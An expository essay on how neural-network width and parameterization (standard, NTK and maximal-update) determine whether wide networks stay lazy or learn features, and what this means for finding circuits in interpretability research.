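# Lazy and feature-learning regimes as neural networks get wider, and whether circuits survive the change

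## Width, scaling rules and the question about circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out some computation and describe that computation in terms a person can follow. The work is slow, and much of it starts on small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with at most two layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers at the time. They hoped to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models.

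Some researchers now want to build policy on that hope. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require leading AI companies to release a small "analog" of each large model, with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters, so that outsiders can study the analog and apply the results to the large model. The paper, written by researchers at the company Martian, argues that interventions found in small models transfer reliably to large ones. Its main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Once researchers have fitted a translation between two models, a vector from the smaller one often works nearly as well in the larger one. That is encouraging for steering, but the largest target model in those experiments had eight billion parameters, and successful transfer doesn't show that both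 models compute the behaviour in the same way.

A model can grow by adding layers or by widening them. Width needs separate treatment because theory predicts two distinct outcomes for very wide networks. Depending on how engineers set the initial weights and learning rates, such a network either learns new internal features or fits its data while barely changing the features it started with.

### Networks, training and width

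A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' outputs are the layer's activations.

The width, written n, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. In a transformer, the width is the dimension of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3's was 12,288.

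The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct answers.

Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate controls the size of the step. Adam, a popular variant for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with tiny gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that this process is fully observable, since anyone who trains a network can record every weight and activation at every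 step. The process is still hard to understand because its parts interact in complicated ways.

To simplify, theorists ask how each quantity grows or shrinks as the width n becomes large. They write Θ(n) for a quantity that, at large n, stays between two fixed positive multiples of n. A Θ(1) quantity neither grows nor vanishes with width, and a Θ(1/n) quantity shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

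The notation helps distinguish two kinds of sum. The sum of n independent random numbers with mean zero is typically Θ(√n), because most of them cancel. If their mean is not zero, the sum is Θ(n). At a width of 10,000, these sums are roughly 100 and roughly 10,000. Both kinds occur in a network, as Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains. The initial weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so the products largely cancel. But the changes that training makes to the weights depend on those activations, so their products tend to add up.

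### Features, circuits and kernel methods

In interpretability, a feature is something in a network's activations that tracks a property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the study of circuits, treats a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer and often just one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows other geometric shapes and adds a causal test. The activation must predict the concept, and changing the activation must change the model's behaviour to match.

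A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph whose nodes are features or larger components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The best-known example in language models involves induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. In the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, these heads appeared only in models with at least two layers, because the computation takes two steps.

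In the layer after the car circuit, InceptionV1 has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The essay calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons, since a layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. A wider layer has less need to share neurons between features, so widening a network could change how it stores a feature even where the feature itself survives.

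Kernel methods are an older kind of learning system, and they learn no features at all. A kernel method starts with a fixed rule K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Given a new input x and m training examples, it predicts

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₘK(x, xₘ).

Training adjusts only the weights α on the examples. If the rule scores a lorry and a barn as similar before training, it still does so afterwards. Such a system can classify well, but training never gives it a wheel detector that it lacked at the start.

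A sufficiently wide neural network can behave like this too, with a similarity rule that comes from its gradients at initialization (the neural tangent kernel). In this lazy regime, the network fits the data while its hidden activations change negligibly. In the feature-learning regime, they change by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider. This difference is fundamental to the search for circuits, because the hidden layers of a fully lazy network remain nearly random after training.

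### The universality hypothesis

The hope that small models can stand in for large ones depends on the universality hypothesis, which is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculative claim and called their own evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers of different design. These are low-level visual features, and they left open whether finding the same features across models was typical.

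Papers disagree about how much circuits research depends on the hypothesis. *Zoom In* argued that the research could survive the hypothesis being false, though researchers would then have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a recent overview, says that if every network could learn its own procedure for the same task, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed. The older position seems more defensible, because a circuit in a widely used model is worth knowing even if it occurs nowhere else. But researchers could no longer use small models as substitutes for larger ones.

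Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find the weak form better supported. The strong form relies mostly on measurements of similarity between representations, which have turned out to be fragile.

Newer comparisons suggest what can vary under the weak form. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code across two languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they differed in which layers handled those concepts and how the circuits built up over depth. Two models are too few to tell whether the training data, the architecture or the random initialization caused the differences.

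*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared training runs that started from different random weights and concluded that their features match only after a rotation of the activation space. This fits Elhage and colleagues' earlier observation that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged. A search for the same feature in the same coordinates could easily fail because of such a rotation alone.

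Even one model can yield several circuit diagrams for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits under five input conditions and measured what share of the circuit appeared in all five. That share fell from 71% in a model with 70 million parameters to 14% in one with 1.4 billion. But the parts that differed were largely interchangeable, so two different diagrams are weak evidence of two mechanisms, particularly in larger models.

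None of these comparisons changes only width. The wording of the hypothesis doesn't cover this either. Whether a network thirty times as wide counts as "similar" to the original depends partly on how its builders set the initial weights and learning rate.

### What has to change when a network gets wider

Suppose someone has a good network of width 256 and wants one of width 8,192. Reusing the same settings often works badly, because each neuron in the later hidden layers now adds up 32 times as many inputs. If the initial weights stay the same size, those sums grow, but if the weights shrink too much, the signal fades as it passes through the layers. The learning rate poses the same problem, since each training step now changes 32 times as many weights feeding into each of those neurons.

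Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Tensor Programs V* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Under the usual scaling rule, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest, where training nearly broke down.

A parameterization is a rule for how initial weight sizes, multipliers (fixed constants inside the network) and learning rates change with width. Two parameterizations matter most here.

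Standard parameterization (SP) is the default in most deep-learning software. It gives layers with more inputs smaller initial weights, which keeps activations at a moderate size at the start of training, and it uses one learning rate for the whole network. As a transformer gets wider, a single training step changes its logits more, but it changes the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) by the same amount as before. A learning rate low enough to keep the logits stable therefore leaves the embeddings almost untrained.

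Maximal-update parameterization (μP) starts the output weights smaller than standard parameterization (SP) does in wide networks, and it scales the learning rates of the input, hidden and output layers separately. It is designed so that every layer's features change by an amount that does not depend on width, and so that the outputs do not grow without limit as the network widens.

### A parameterization relates one width to another

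SP and μP are rules for scaling a network to a larger width, rather than two kinds of network. *Tensor Programs V* defines a parameterization as a rule for changing the settings when the width changes, which need not fix them at any particular width. Under SP, for example, the variance of a hidden layer's initial weights must halve when its number of inputs doubles, but SP doesn't fix the variance at the starting width.

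That freedom makes it possible to pick a base width, where the two rules agree exactly. The table shows an example from the same paper, a plain two-hidden-layer network trained with gradient descent. The base width is 128, and η is the learning rate at that width.

| Setting | Width 128, either rule | Width 1,024, SP | Width 1,024, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, second hidden layer | 1/128 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
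| Initial variance, output weights | 1/128 | 1/1,024 | 1/8,192 |
| Learning rate, input weights | η | η | 8η |
| Learning rate, second hidden layer | η | η | η |
| Learning rate, output weights | η | η | η/8 |

The two scaling rules give the same network at width 128, so inspecting it cannot reveal which rule its makers intended. At width 1,024, they produce two networks that train differently.

In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) widened an image classifier from width 64 under two scaling rules, μP and the NTK parameterization. The latter is a relative of SP under which very wide networks become kernel methods. The two versions trained identically at width 64. As the width increased, the test loss improved under μP and got worse under the NTK parameterization. Someone who saw only the NTK results might have concluded that wide networks learn poorly.

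The statement "this network is in μP" therefore has meaning only in relation to a second width. Most circuit analyses concern a single trained model, for which the label is meaningless. That model's initial weights and learning rates still affect how far its features moved during training, but they do not determine what wider versions would look like, because the same model can be widened under different scaling rules.

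Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) encountered the same issue in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, where they train a neural network to read the weights of small networks and predict properties of much larger ones. They observe that if the training of the large networks bears no relation to that of the small ones, nothing learned from the small ones can carry over, however good the reading network is. Much the same limit applies to a person who reads weights in search of circuits.

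Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in the width-64 classifier from earlier. If the classifier is widened using μP, the wider networks keep learning features however wide they get. If it is instead widened towards the classical infinite-width limit, the networks approach what *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) describes as a kernel method that can no longer adapt its internal features. The narrow network and its circuit are the same in both cases. If the scaling rule determines whether the wide networks learn features, what can the researcher conclude about a wide network from a circuit in a narrow one?

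## How a wide network can fit data while its features barely change

If engineers widen the width-64 classifier far enough under the NTK parameterization, training hardly changes its hidden activations, yet the network still learns to classify images. It can do this even though an image affects the output only through those activations, because gradient descent shifts each of its many neurons slightly in the direction that helps, and these small shifts add up in the output.

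### One gradient step in a network with one hidden layer

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work through a very small case. Their network takes a single number x, has n hidden neurons and produces a single number:

f(x) = (1/√n) × [v₁φ(u₁x) + v₂φ(u₂x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx)].

Here uᵢ is the input weight of neuron i, vᵢ is its output weight, and φ is the nonlinear function. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The output multiplier 1/√n keeps the initial output at a moderate size, since a sum of n independent random terms is typically Θ(√n).

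Now take one step of gradient descent on a training input x₀, with learning rate η. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is negative when the output ought to rise. By the chain rule, the step changes the two weights of neuron i by

Δuᵢ = −ηχ × vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀ / √n

Δvᵢ = −ηχ × φ(uᵢx₀) / √n,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Both changes contain 1/√n, because the multiplier reduces each neuron's influence on the output and therefore its gradient too. The other factors have a size of about 1. Each neuron's activation therefore shifts by about 1/√n, which is of order 0.1 for n = 100 and of order 0.01 for n = 10,000.

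The output changes partly because the activations shifted and partly because the output weights did. The shifted activations contribute approximately

−ηχ × x₀x × (1/n) × [sum over all neurons of vᵢ² φ′(uᵢx₀) φ′(uᵢx)].

The gradient step moves neurons with positive output weights one way and neurons with negative output weights the other way. When the network computes its output, it multiplies each neuron's change by that neuron's output weight again, which gives a factor of vᵢ², so the signs cancel. The n terms in the sum therefore mostly have the same sign, and dividing the sum by n leaves a finite number.

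The table gives approximate figures for a ReLU network with x = x₀ = 1 and ηχ = −1. About half the neurons are active on this input.

| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in one active neuron | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| That neuron's weight in the output, with the multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Its contribution to the output change | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Number of active neurons | 50 | 5,000 |
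| Total contribution of the shifted activations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical total if the signs were random | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The changes in the output weights add another 0.5 at either width, so the output rises by about 1. A third contribution, from the product of the two kinds of change, is at most of order 1/√n here, so it becomes negligible in very wide networks.

### The network as a linear function of its weights

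When weights move so little, a straight-line approximation around their initial values describes the network well:

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the list of initial weights, Δθ is the list of changes to them, and the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. This linearized network is linear in its weights but can still be a very nonlinear function of its input.

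*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) estimates the error of this approximation for a simple three-layer network. The straight-line term stays at about 1 as the width n grows. The next term, from curvature, scales as ‖Δh‖²/n, where ‖Δh‖² is the sum of the squared shifts of all the neurons in a hidden layer. If each of the n neurons shifts by 1/√n, that sum is about 1 and the error is about 1/n, but if the shifts don't shrink with width, the sum is about n and the error is as large as the straight-line term. Karkada concludes that wide networks train lazily if and only if they are linearized.

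The gradients in the linearized network define a measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same weight changes would move both of their outputs. For the one-hidden-layer network, the NTK is the sum of two averages over neurons:

- the average of φ(uᵢx) φ(uᵢx′), which comes from the output weights
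- the average of xx′ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢx) φ′(uᵢx′), which comes from the input weights.

Averages over many random neurons approach fixed values, so two very wide networks with different initial weights have almost the same NTK. In the numerical example, both averages are 0.5.

A training step on the example xₜ now changes the prediction for every input x according to the rule

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − η K(x, xₜ) χₜ.

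This is kernel gradient descent. An error on one training example changes the prediction for another input in proportion to the similarity between the two, and that similarity never changes. Adding up the steps gives the kernel formula introduced earlier, plus the network's random initial output. Each training example's weight in the formula is the sum of the −ηχ terms from the steps that used it.

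The first of the two averages is also the feature kernel, which compares inputs by their hidden activations. Training shifts each activation by about 1/√n, so it changes each product φ(uᵢx) φ(uᵢx′) by about 1/√n. The average of these changes is smaller, of order 1/n, because the shifts carry the random signs of the output weights and mostly cancel. The output changes by order 1 because it multiplies each shift by the same output weight again, which makes the signs agree, and divides the sum by √n instead of n. At width 10,000, a step that moves the output by 1 therefore changes the feature kernel by order 0.0001.

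The argument assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu mention a toy model by other researchers in which a large learning rate pushes a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width.

### Output scale can make a network of any width lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the underlying cause of laziness is scale, not width. They multiply a model's output by a constant α, after arranging for the output to start at zero. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights produces a large change in the output, so the model can fit its data before the weights have moved far enough to alter the gradients. Over a fixed training time, and with the loss suitably rescaled, the weights move by at most an amount proportional to 1/α. The gap between the outputs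 of the model and its linearized version shrinks at the same rate. The proof covers almost any smooth model trained by gradient descent, including models that are not neural networks.

Width matters because the usual multipliers depend on it. For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum over its n neurons by α(n), Chizat and colleagues bound the departure from linear behaviour by roughly

1/√n + 1/(n × α(n)).

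With a multiplier of 1/√n, both terms go to zero as the network gets wider, and the network becomes lazy. With 1/n, the second term stays at 1, and the wide network can keep learning features. This case leads to the mean-field limit.

Large initial weights can have the same effect as a large multiplier. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of just 20 ReLU neurons on 15 points labelled by a three-neuron network. When the initial weights were small, the neurons moved towards the directions of the three that had generated the labels, but when the initial weights were large, they hardly moved. The network fit the training points almost perfectly in both cases.

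They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10. As they raised α from 1 to 10 million in VGG-11, a standard network, its test accuracy fell and then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 scored 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A widened ResNet, another common design, scored 91.0% and 56.7% respectively. In the lazy versions, the ReLU neurons were active on the same inputs before and after training.

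These gaps probably exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% on its own training data, a poor fit that the paper attributes to a badly conditioned optimization problem. A different method with random, untrained features scored 84.2% on the same test.

### Richness as a separate dial

*Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov et al.) combines the effects of output scale and width in one expression. If a network of width n under the NTK parameterization has an extra output multiplier α, and the learning rate is proportional to 1/α², each training step shifts the hidden activations by about 1/(α√n). Setting α = 1/√n makes this shift independent of width, which gives μP.

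*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) starts from μP and divides the output by a further constant γ, called the richness. This is equivalent to setting α = 1/(γ√n), so the shift in activations is about γ at every width. The network in the worked example has α = 1, so its richness is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Raising α to 10 at width 100 would lower the richness to 0.01, making the narrow network as lazy as the wide one.

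A model with a single repeated weight shows why γ has this effect. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the same weight w in each of two layers, with w starting at 1. For an input of 1, subtracting the starting output and dividing by γ gives (w² − 1)/γ. For this to reach a target of 1, w must become √(1 + γ).

| Range | Example γ | Final w (starts at 1) | Behaviour in full networks |
|---|---|---|---|
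| Lazy (γ far below 1) | 0.01 | 1.005 | Training follows a nearly fixed kernel |
| Rich (γ around 1) | 1 | 1.41 | Hidden features change substantially |
| Ultra-rich (γ far above 1) | 100 | 10.05 | The loss stays flat for a long time, then drops, sometimes in several steps |

In the ultra-rich range, the flat period is not idle. The hidden layers are already aligning with the task before the loss falls.

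The experiments behind these ranges covered values of γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in several architectures, including vision transformers. Even the transformers became lazy when γ was small enough. Two lazy networks learned nearly identical functions, and two rich networks had learned very similar functions by the end of training. But a lazy network and a rich one learned different functions, so γ affects what a network computes as well as how.

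Networks with high richness (large γ) also did well in these experiments, usually matching or beating those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough. However, the networks saw fresh data at every step, and earlier studies that reused a fixed dataset found that strong feature learning could hurt performance.

A network can be lazy in practice even under μP. If γ is 0.0001, the activations move by only about 0.0001 at every width, so the features are effectively frozen. This still formally counts as feature learning, as does μP with any fixed γ above zero, because the shift in activations doesn't vanish as the width grows.

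Experimenters can also change the richness by accident. Karkada points out that widening an NTK-parameterized network while keeping its multiplier fixed makes it lazier, so an experimenter who does this is comparing networks that differ in both width and richness.

### What an interpreter would find in a lazy network

The hidden features of a fully lazy network stay essentially as they were at random initialization. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared small lazy and rich networks trained on a circular classification task. The lazy network kept the mostly random representation it had before training. Some established similarity measures still rated the two networks as almost identical, so a high similarity score doesn't show that both learned features.

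In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), rich networks learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, while lazy ones projected every input at random into the hidden layer. The experimenters withheld one region of the inputs during training on XOR, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. Only the rich networks answered correctly in that region.

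What a lazy network has learned is stored in many tiny, coordinated weight changes. In the one-hidden-layer network, the total change to neuron i's input weight is

−(η/√n) × vᵢ × [sum over training steps of χₜ φ′(uᵢxₜ) xₜ].

With ReLU, the change in a neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activated it. A researcher who had saved the initial weights could subtract them from the trained weights to recover this sum. But the neuron's random initialization determines which inputs are included, and the neuron has not become a detector for anything.

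Deleting neurons one at a time, a common way to look for circuits, would reveal little because it would mostly measure the effect of the random initial weights. At width 10,000, a typical active neuron contributes about 0.01 to the output before training, with a random sign, and one training step like the one in the example changes that contribution by only about 0.0001. The kernel formula is a better description of the whole network.

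A network can reach good test accuracy even if its features barely change. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trained two-layer networks at five levels of richness on a simple classification task, and test accuracy was nearly the same at all five levels. Ranking the networks by how much their weights changed did not always give the correct order of richness either. Comparing the feature kernel before and after training is a more direct check on the features, but it requires a copy of the initial network.

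*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks in practical use are often far from the lazy limit. The theory is therefore no reason to dismiss meaningful features that an interpreter finds in one of them. The fully lazy network is a limiting case, and the practical question is how close a given network comes to it.

### Why pretraining leaves nothing to transfer

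Pretraining means training a network on one task, often with plentiful data, so that it does better on another. In the simplest version, linear transfer learning, engineers discard the output layer, freeze the hidden features and train a new output layer on the second task. The result depends on the frozen features only through the feature kernel. In the kernel limit, pretraining doesn't change that kernel from its value at initialization, so it doesn't improve performance on the second task.

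Yang and Hu prove the stronger result that a pretrained network in the kernel limit does no better on the second task than a randomly initialized one, even if engineers train the whole network on that task. Adding a new deep network on top of the old features doesn't help either.

Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours, illustrates the problem. A standard test uses the vectors to complete analogies, such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" In the kernel limit, the word vectors remain random and unrelated to one another. The method therefore in effect picks an answer at random from a vocabulary of about 71,000 words, which gives a theoretical accuracy of practically zero. After training, the infinite-width μP network scored 43.3%, and a finite network of width 1,024 scored 42.6%. Training on a larger body of text raised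 the μP limit's score to 56.5%, while the theoretical accuracy of the kernel limit stayed at zero.

The failure is less complete when the pretrained output layer stays in place, because that layer can carry information to the new task. Yang and Hu tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network had to tell five characters apart after seeing one example of each. The best kernel limit scored 47.8%, well above the 20% from guessing. The μP limit reached 66.4%, even though its network was linear.

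Between these extremes, the benefit of pretraining depends on richness. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, derive an exact formula for a two-layer linear network with unlimited pretraining data. The first task depends on one direction in the input space, and pretraining makes the feature kernel more sensitive to that direction. The added sensitivity is

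√(1 + γ²) − 1,

where γ is the richness during pretraining. It is about 0.41 when γ is 1 but only 0.00005 when γ is 0.01. Any added sensitivity helps on a second task that depends at least partly on the same direction, and with none the network does exactly as well as one that starts from random weights.

But more richness does not always improve transfer. Lauditi and colleagues find that when pretraining data are scarce, a rich network can fit its features to chance patterns in the small sample and may then do worse on the second task than a network with no pretraining.

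## How initialization and learning-rate scaling decide the regime

The one-hidden-layer network in the worked example became lazy because of its output multiplier, 1/√n. A deeper network has more such settings, since every layer has its own initial weights and can have its own learning rate. Yang and Hu classified every rule that scales these settings by powers of the width. They found that a single number, r, computed from the rule, determines whether a very wide network learns features.

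### Scaling rules as lists of exponents

Yang and Hu call these rules abc-parametrizations, after the three kinds of exponent that define them:

- Multiplier (a): each layer uses the weights n^(−a) × w, where w is the matrix that training changes.
- Initial scale (b): the entries of w start as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation n^(−b).
- Learning rate (c): the whole network trains with the rate η × n^(−c), where η does not depend on the width.

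Each layer has its own a and b, but all layers share one c.

The starting network depends only on the sum a + b, but training also depends on how that sum is split between a and b. A multiplier of n^(−a) shrinks both the gradient for w and the effect of the resulting change in w, each by a factor of n^(−a). Raising a and lowering b by the same amount therefore slows a layer's training without altering its starting weights. This lets a rule with a single c give each layer its own effective learning rate.

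Two lists of exponents can describe the same training run. Adding any number θ to every a, while subtracting θ from every b and 2θ from c, doesn't change the function the network computes at any step. The mean-field rule for a network with one hidden layer has a = 0 for the input weights, a = 1 for the output weights, b = 0 throughout and c = −1. Setting θ = −1/2 turns it into μP.

### How far the features move

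During training, the activations in the last hidden layer of a network of width n move by about n^(−r). This movement does not depend on width if r is 0, and shrinks like 1/√n if r is 1/2.

The formula for r comes from following one training step through a layer of hidden weights. The step changes the weight matrix by about n^(−c−2a) times the outer product of the gradients at the layer's neurons and the activations coming into the layer. The next input produces similar incoming activations, so the n products of old and new activations mostly share a sign and add up to order n. Each neuron therefore shifts by about n^(1−c−2a) times its gradient.

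That gradient is about as large as the output weights, because it reaches the hidden neurons through them. The output weights start at a size of n^(−aₒᵤₜ−bₒᵤₜ), and training adds changes of size n^(−2aₒᵤₜ−c). The larger of the two sets the scale. Collecting the exponents gives

r = min(aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ, 2aₒᵤₜ + c) + (c − 1) + (the smallest layer term).

The layer term is 2a for hidden weights and 2a + 1 for input weights. Input weights have the extra 1 because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network widens, so the sum over inputs does not add a factor of n. The formula takes the smallest layer term because the layer that causes the most movement dominates the total.

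The table shows three rules for a network with at least two hidden layers. Where a cell lists three values, they apply to the input, hidden and output weights, in that order.

| Quantity | SP with learning rate 1/n | NTK parameterization | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| b | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ, 2aₒᵤₜ + c) | min(1/2, 1) = 1/2 | min(1/2, 1) = 1/2 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
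| c − 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Layer term, input weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer term, hidden weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r | 1/2 + 0 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1 + 1 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

With the constant learning rate that deep-learning software uses by default (c = 0), SP has r = −1, so its features would grow without limit as the network widens.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, measured these exponents directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers, at widths from 16 to 4,096, to tell airplanes from cars in 200 small photographs. Between the start and end of training, the relative change in the second hidden layer's features stayed roughly the same at every width under μP but fell as 1/√n under the NTK parameterization. All the networks reached nearly zero training loss, so the difference was not visible in the loss.

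### The Dynamical Dichotomy theorem

Some scaling rules are useless at large width. Yang and Hu set aside two groups of them. A rule is unstable if the activations or the logits grow without limit as the network widens, and trivial if the network's outputs stop changing during training. Stability comes down to a few conditions on the exponents:

- At the start, a + b must equal 0 for the input weights and 1/2 for the hidden weights, and must be at least 1/2 for the output weights.
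- The features must not blow up, so r must be at least 0.
- The logits must not blow up, so 2aₒᵤₜ + c and aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ + r must both be at least 1.

Training changes the logits in two ways, by altering the output weights and by altering the features that pass through the original output weights. Each of the two sums in the last condition corresponds to one of these. A stable rule is nontrivial if at least one of the sums equals 1.

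The Dynamical Dichotomy theorem places every stable, nontrivial rule in exactly one of two classes. If r is 0, the last layer's features and the feature kernel both change during training by amounts that do not vanish as width grows. If r is greater than 0, the network's outputs follow kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

Yang and Hu define the kernel regime by how the outputs evolve, without mentioning features, so this is more than a matter of definition. The theorem rules out a very wide network whose features stay frozen but which trains in some way more complicated than a kernel method. It also rules out one whose features all rotate together, leaving the similarities between inputs unchanged.

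In the kernel regime, someone who knows a network's current output for every input, along with the kernel and the training data, can predict how the next training step will change those outputs. In the feature-learning regime, they would also need to know the network's internal state. Yang and Hu give an example with two networks that both output zero for every input. One is a newly initialized μP network in the infinite-width limit. The other is a ReLU network in which an earlier, far too large learning rate has switched off every neuron. Another training step changes the first network's outputs but leaves the second network unchanged.

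The proof assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for other nonlinear activation functions, but it fails for linear networks. For example, if a linear network has one hidden layer and only its input weights train, its features can change substantially while its outputs still follow a fixed kernel. The classification also does not account for constant factors, including the richness γ.

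The sharp division exists only in the limit of infinite width. Karkada explains that a finite-width network changes smoothly from lazy to rich behaviour as its exponent changes. For a rule with an r of 0.1, the theoretical label would be a poor guide to any network that someone could build. The theorem places the rule in the kernel regime, but at a width of 10,000 its activations still move by about 0.4, and this movement would shrink to 0.1 only at a width of ten billion.

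### Why standard parameterization forces a choice

Under SP, aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ is 1/2. The stability conditions require aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ + r to be at least 1, so r must be at least 1/2 whatever the learning rate. The same is true of the NTK parameterization. Both parameterizations initialize the output weights too large for features to change freely.

The output weights start at about 1/√n. As in the one-hidden-layer example, training shifts the features in directions aligned with these weights, so their effects add up and change the logit by about √n times the shift in each feature. The logit therefore avoids growing with width only if each feature shifts by no more than about 1/√n.

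Yang and Hu show this in a linear network with two hidden layers, training only the weights between them. With a learning rate of n^(−c), one step under SP changes each activation in the second hidden layer by about n^(1/2−c) and the output by about n^(1−c). The table gives the orders of magnitude at a width of 10,000.

| Rule | Learning rate | Change in a hidden activation | Change in the output |
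|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| SP | 0.01 (1/√n) | 1 | 100 |
| SP | 0.0001 (1/n) | 0.01 | 1 |
| SP with the output divided by √n | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under standard parameterization (SP), any learning rate above order 1/n makes the output change by an amount that grows with the width n. At order 1/n, the output change does not grow with width, but the hidden layer hardly moves. The input weights are fixed here, but training them at that rate would have even less effect, shifting the first hidden layer by about n^(−3/2) per step, or one millionth at n = 10,000.

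In the second row, the hidden activations move by the right amount and r is 0, but the output changes by about √n. Yang and Hu exclude this case as unstable, although the cross-entropy loss used for most classifiers and language models can tolerate growing logits.

They also tested their prediction about learning rates by training ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss. The highest workable rate fell in proportion to 1/width under SP but stayed the same under μP. They point out that their negative result about SP concerns the infinite-width limit and does not contradict the feature learning that people observe in SP networks of finite width.

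### What μP changes in each layer

Yang and Hu build μP from SP in two steps. In the first, shown in the last row of the table, they divide the output by √n and use a learning rate that doesn't depend on width. The output weights now have an effective size of 1/n, so n aligned terms add up to about 1. This also shrinks the initial output to about 1/√n. The initial output shrinks with width under every feature-learning rule, because with r at 0 the stability conditions require aₒᵤₜ + bₒᵤₜ to be at least 1. In the infinite-width limit, such a network initially outputs exactly zero.

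After this change the network learns features, but training the input weights still shifts the first hidden layer by only about 1/n. To fix this, Yang and Hu's second step puts a multiplier of √n on the input weights and starts their trainable values smaller by the same factor. This leaves the initial network unchanged but makes the first layer learn n times faster.

A rule with only the first change already has an r of 0 and counts as feature learning, but its first layer stays random in the limit. Someone looking for circuits therefore can't assume from the label that every layer has learned something. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable abc-parametrization in which every layer's weights change as much as stability allows and the initial output weights also keep a real influence on training.

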